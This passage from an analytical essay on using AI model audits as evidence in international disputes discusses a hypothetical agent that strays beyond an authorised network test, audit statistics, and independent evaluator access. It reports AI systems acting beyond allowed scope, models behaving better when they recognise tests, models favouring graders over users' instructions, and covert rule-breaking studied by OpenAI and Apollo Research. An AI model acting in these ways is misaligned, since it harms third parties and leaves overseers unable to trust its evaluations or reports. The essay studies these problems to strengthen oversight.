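|---|---|---|
| These companies controlled the accounts | Names and a description of the routes | Log-in, payment and device records, and a witness to explain the links |
| They took billions of tokens | Totals | The logs, or a fair sample, and the method of counting |
| They trained named models on the outputs | A statement | Training files, insiders, or tests on the models |
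| The Chinese government knew | "Likely" | Official documents or messages |

Evidence that a company queried a model does not by itself show that the company trained on the answers. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but writing code with a tool is different from training a model on its output. A court would need to know how the agencies separated the two uses in their totals.

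Several companies reported attacks, and their reports could be valuable corroboration if each had identified the same Chinese firm from its own logs. But the companies compete with the accused firm, and the agencies recommend that they share intelligence. Once one company shares its list of suspects, the others' later identifications are no longer independent. Each company should date and preserve its own conclusions before seeing anyone else's.

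The agencies also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. This could create useful evidence, because an unusual planted error that later appeared in a Chinese model would be hard to explain innocently. The company would have to log each altered answer and the reason for it. Otherwise, nobody could tell the planted errors in its records from its model's ordinary mistakes.

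These gaps are reasonable in a security warning. The advisory was meant to help companies detect distillation, and publishing the detection methods would have helped the accused avoid them. A court could hear such material in private, but relying on evidence that the accused company could not test would be unfair, as the Strasbourg judges held about the ByLock data.

No court is examining the accusation yet. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. The United States would also need China's consent to bring the dispute before the ICJ. The companies' logs may therefore expire before any judge has the power to ask for them.

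## Could an audit of a model's behaviour prove a case?

A model audit could test the consultancy's excuse that its agent strayed from an authorised job. Suppose state B hires an auditor. She builds a simulated network, gives the same AI model the consultancy's instructions to test one client's systems, and runs the agent 400 times. In 12 runs it tries to log in to machines that don't belong to the client.

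The provider's logs record one night in March, whereas the auditor ran her tests months later on a network she had built, so applying her results to the hospital requires an inference. Judges would presumably treat her work as expert evidence if state B commissioned it for the case, and as third-party fact-finding if a research group had published it earlier for its own reasons. The presumption for phone records shouldn't apply in either case, because someone chose the question, the setting and what counted as the model straying.

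No international court appears to have ruled on a model audit as of early December 2026, but the ICJ relied on an experiment in the Corfu Channel case. The judges had to decide whether Albania could have failed to notice someone laying mines off its coast. They sent naval experts there, who tested at night whether lookouts on the shore would notice a boat. The judges gave "great weight" to the experts' opinion and concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. A party's own test of an AI model lacks two advantages of this experiment, which the Court's experts ran on the real coastline.

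### What the 12 runs could prove

American courts distinguish between whether a chemical can cause a disease and whether it caused a particular patient's disease. The audit is evidence only on the first kind of question. It shows that the agent can stray, but the audit would have had the same result if a thief had stolen the consultancy's password and ordered the attack. Trying to log in to a stranger's machine is also very different from switching off a hospital's log-in server, and perhaps none of the 12 runs included anything like that.

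The audit is much better evidence of what the consultancy should have expected. If the agent strays in 3% of jobs and the consultancy ran 200 jobs a year, it should have expected about six incidents a year, and the chance of having none was about 0.2% (0.97^200). A director who had read such an audit before March could hardly call straying unforeseeable, so the date he received it would matter as much as the numbers in it.

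An ICC prosecutor would need more than that, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires that the accused meant to cause a consequence or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A 3% risk per job falls far short of that standard. The audit would be more useful in an arbitration over whether the consultancy had been careless, or in a claim that state B had failed to protect its patients from a known danger.

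### What another party needs to repeat the test

An opposing expert can test the auditor's result only by running the same experiment. That requires a fuller record than most written reports contain.

| What to record | Why a repeat could fail without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, ideally with a hash of its weights | The provider may have changed the model under the same name |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | One sentence about staying within the client's network could change the result |
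| Tools and simulated network | An agent that can't scan for other machines can't stray to them |
| Sampling settings | They control how often the model makes unlikely choices |
| Test items | Different instructions test a different behaviour |
| Scoring method | One expert may count a failed log-in attempt and another may not |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | An auditor could report only the runs that suited her client |

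The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Two models with the same weights can still behave very differently because of the sampling settings. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score *z*, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / sum of e^(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

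*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the agent can either stay in the client's network or leave it, and staying scores 3.5 higher. At a temperature of 1, it leaves about 2.9% of the time. At 0.5, it leaves about 0.09% of the time, roughly 30 times less often. An opposing expert who tested at the lower temperature could truthfully report never having seen the agent leave the network.

Identical inputs often produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups whose size depends on demand, and the size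 of the group affects tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. When the researchers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

An expert who tests a model on the provider's servers can't expect to reproduce a single run word for word, because other customers' activity can affect the output. The expert can still reproduce how often the model shows a given behaviour. Judges should therefore ask whether a second set of runs gives a similar percentage, and shouldn't treat a different transcript as a sign that the expert made something up.

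The provider can also change a hosted model between the two sets of runs. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84% of the time in its March 2023 version and 51% in its June version. Providers now commonly offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they also retire them, and may alter the safety filters around a model without changing its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to repeat the runs later, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to run the model.

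### How many runs are enough?

The auditor's estimate is 12 / 400, or 3%. Because the 400 runs are a sample, she should also report a 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit her results reasonably well. With Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages, the interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%.

Suppose the provider's expert runs the same test 20 times and sees no straying. This sounds like a contradiction, but if the true rate is 3%, the chance of 20 clean runs is:

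0.97^20 ≈ 54%

If the true rate is 3%, he was more likely than not to see nothing. His result fits any true rate up to about 14%, so it hardly bears on the dispute. At 3%, 100 runs would all be clean about 5% of the time (0.97^100). At 1.7%, the bottom of the auditor's interval, they would all be clean about 18% of the time, and he would need about 175 runs to bring that down to 5%.

| Clean runs by the opposing expert | Chance if the true rate is 3% | Chance if it is 1.7% |
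|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 71% |
| 100 | 5% | 18% |
| 175 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

Cost is a poor reason to do only 20 runs. If each run used 200,000 tokens at $10 per million, 400 runs would cost $800, far less than a day of lawyers' time. Getting access to the right version of the model is harder than paying for the runs.

The interval also assumes that the 400 runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the auditor wrote 40 versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. If all 12 strays came from two versions, she has learned a lot about those two and little about the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per version and ρ measures how alike the results from the same version are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per version and a ρ of 0.5, the 400 runs give about as much information as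 73 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 0.9% to 9.8%. A defence lawyer should ask which versions produced the strays, and whether any of them resembles what the consultancy typed.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins, Govind Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On the AUC scale, which is also used for deepfake detectors, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models tested are now well over a year old, so newer ones may well do better.

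There is good evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that being aware of a test made models less likely to act covertly, so some of that improvement may not carry over to real use. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests.

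Models' awareness of being tested had become a bigger problem by 2026. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked on testing so often in Apollo Research's early trials that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described further joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment benchmarks merely because training taught them to game the benchmarks.

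Some invented numbers show how far this could distort an audit. Suppose the agent strays in 3% of the jobs it takes for real and in 0.3% of those it takes for tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The audit would then measure:

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.84%

The auditor would see about three strays in 400 runs, while customers saw them more than three times as often. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than a damaging one, and a provider that uses a clean audit in its defence should have to show how often its model seemed to recognise the test.

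Recognising a test can also make a model more aggressive. If it takes the simulated network for a hacking game, it may attack everything because it assumes that nothing is real. State B's auditor should therefore read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, in each of the 12 runs. A remark such as "this looks like an exercise, so any target is fair" would badly weaken her inference. Finding no such remark would be only mildly reassuring, since models don't always write down what influences them.

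The best remedy in the hospital case would be to build the test from the consultancy's own log, with the same instructions, tools and network layout as on 14 March. A test copied from a real job is harder for the model to recognise as a test, and it also answers the objection that the auditor invented an unrealistic situation.

### Who marks the answers?

People rarely read every run of a large audit, so auditors often use another AI model as a grader to read each transcript and decide whether the behaviour occurred. Graders make mistakes, so they need a known error rate, as human experts do. In *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research papers, Giulio Starace and colleagues (2025) compared AI graders with human experts. Their best grader had an F1 score of 0.83, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives that it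 found. If the two shares were equal, about one in six of the grader's positive verdicts were wrong, and it missed about one in six of the true cases.

Such errors matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real strays but wrongly flags 2% of innocent runs. It would flag eight runs out of 400 even if the agent never strayed. A result of 12 flagged runs then implies a true rate of:

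(3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) ≈ 1.1%

On these figures, about four of the 12 flagged runs would be real and the rest would be false alarms, which is the same problem as with a deepfake detector. A person can sort them out by reading the 12 transcripts in a day or two.

It takes longer to find cases the grader missed. If a person reads 100 of the 388 unflagged transcripts and finds none, the grader could still plausibly have missed as many as nine, which would raise the total from 12 to 21. The auditor should give the other side all 400 transcripts so that its expert can choose which to read.

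A grader can also be too lenient. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as training by trial and reward progresses. If the auditor's grader resembles the one used in training, the model may have learned to produce what such a grader rewards. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a grader from a different company and checking it against transcripts that people have already marked.

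### Who did the audit, and on whose terms?

Myanmar's lawyers wanted the ICJ to judge UN reports by their source, method, quality and access, and the same criteria suit an audit. Access would raise a different problem for audits, though, because AI companies invite auditors in and set the conditions, whereas Myanmar kept the UN investigators out.

The conditions for independent evaluation changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made a similar commitment. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give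 such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The best-documented terms differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
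| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Its own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

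Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there is no veto, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company has the power to redact. Mowshowitz (2026) gives Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

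#### Source

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Judges should probably treat Goodfire's findings about OpenAI's models as they would an OpenAI employee's, though they may still believe them.

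A record of published disagreement with a company is better evidence of an auditor's independence than any clause in a contract, and METR has such a record with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

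#### Method and quality

METR's objections in May were about ordinary matters of method, including a survey's sample size, how its questions were framed, and how finely they distinguished between answers. A judge can understand such criticisms without knowing how a model works.

An agreed standard to measure an audit against is harder to find. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Lawyers could use her argument against almost any audit that makes a broad claim, such as "this model is safe". The argument is much weaker against a narrow claim, such as that an agent strayed in 12 of 400 runs of a described test.

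#### Access

An auditor who sees only the finished model may miss the version that did the harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce's restriction on publishing results about internal models matters because a dispute over a similar incident would concern those models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so a party to a case would at least know which document to ask for. Bosnia also knew which document it needed, but the ICJ refused to ask Serbia for unredacted copies of its minutes.

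Assessors also have difficulty talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

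Apollo Research also can't publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some merit for a judge, because an attested statement has a known source that will vouch for it. But it gives OpenAI some control over the most damaging kind of evidence, such as an engineer's remark that everyone knew about the problem. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest.

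#### Redactions and delays

Redactions weaken an audit less if readers know how they affect its findings. For its November review, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. A court could reasonably require such a statement from every auditor.

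Delayed publication is a less obvious threat to an audit's value as evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask assessors to postpone publication, and that the principles it issued in September include time to fix problems first. Delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers. But a fix also replaces the model the auditor tested, so judges could end up with a report about a version that nobody can run. Auditors should therefore get the company's agreement to preserve the tested version before they hand over their findings.

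### Making audits checkable

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said about the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. No court or treaty requires an audit to be repeatable. The measures below are proposals, and each has drawbacks.

#### Signed logs

An auditor can write down her plan before she starts, including the instructions, the scoring rule and the number of runs, and send its hash to a time-stamping service. Her software can then record every run in a chained log like the one Quick recommends for the ICC. Nobody could later drop 200 inconvenient runs or change the definition of straying without breaking the chain. This costs almost nothing, and Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, already saves a log of each evaluation.

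The log wouldn't prove which model had answered. The provider could sign every response together with the model's exact version, but the auditor would still have to trust the provider. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the model and the test inside a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement of what it ran. The provider and the auditor don't need to see each other's secrets. Judges would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design, and researchers have broken into such sealed areas before.

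#### Weights in escrow

Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral body would keep a copy of the tested model until any dispute was over. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs perhaps $50 a month to store. But protecting the copy is expensive, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the provider's safeguards, and escrow adds another place to steal them from. The neutral body would also need the provider's software and suitable hardware to run the model.

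For most audits, a cheaper arrangement seems better, in which the provider keeps the weights and the neutral body holds only their hash. If a dispute arises, a tester goes to the provider, checks that the stored file matches the hash and runs the experiment there. This fails if the provider deletes the file, but if the provider had promised to keep it, the deletion would be good grounds for an adverse inference.

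#### Testers appointed by the court

Article 50 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court ask any person or body to carry out an inquiry or give an expert opinion, which is how the Corfu Channel experiment came about. A tester could run the 400 jobs with an expert from each side present, after both had agreed on the instructions and the scoring rule. Agreeing in advance would remove many of the disputes described above, including those over temperature and what counts as straying.

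The main objection is a shortage of independent testers. Most people who know how to test the most advanced models work for the companies that build them or for groups that depend on those companies for access. In the report on its four-company pilot, METR discusses how working relationships affected the process. Both sides should also be able to run their own extra tests on the same model.

#### Trade secrets

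A provider will say that its weights, system prompt and internal tests are worth billions and that an opponent's expert might leak them. The concern is fair, and courts can address it with closed hearings, a tester bound to secrecy, or a public report that gives the rates but withholds the test items. Keeping the test items secret also protects the audit, because developers could train a later model on published ones.

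The ByLock case shows that such secrecy has limits, as an ICC case had shown years earlier. In June 2008 the ICC's judges halted the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga shortly before his trial, because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents on condition of secrecy and couldn't show them to the defence. The trial began only after the judges gained access to the documents. A prosecutor who accepts a confidential audit from an AI company risks having the case halted in the same way.

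If the provider refuses to let anyone run the model, state B's figure of 12 runs in 400 would remain an untested claim by a party's own expert. The ICJ could take formal note of the refusal only if the provider's state was a party and could have compelled access. Otherwise the judges would have to rely on the hospital's capture, the consultancy's log and the prompts, and treat the audit as a reason to look harder in those records for signs that the model strayed.
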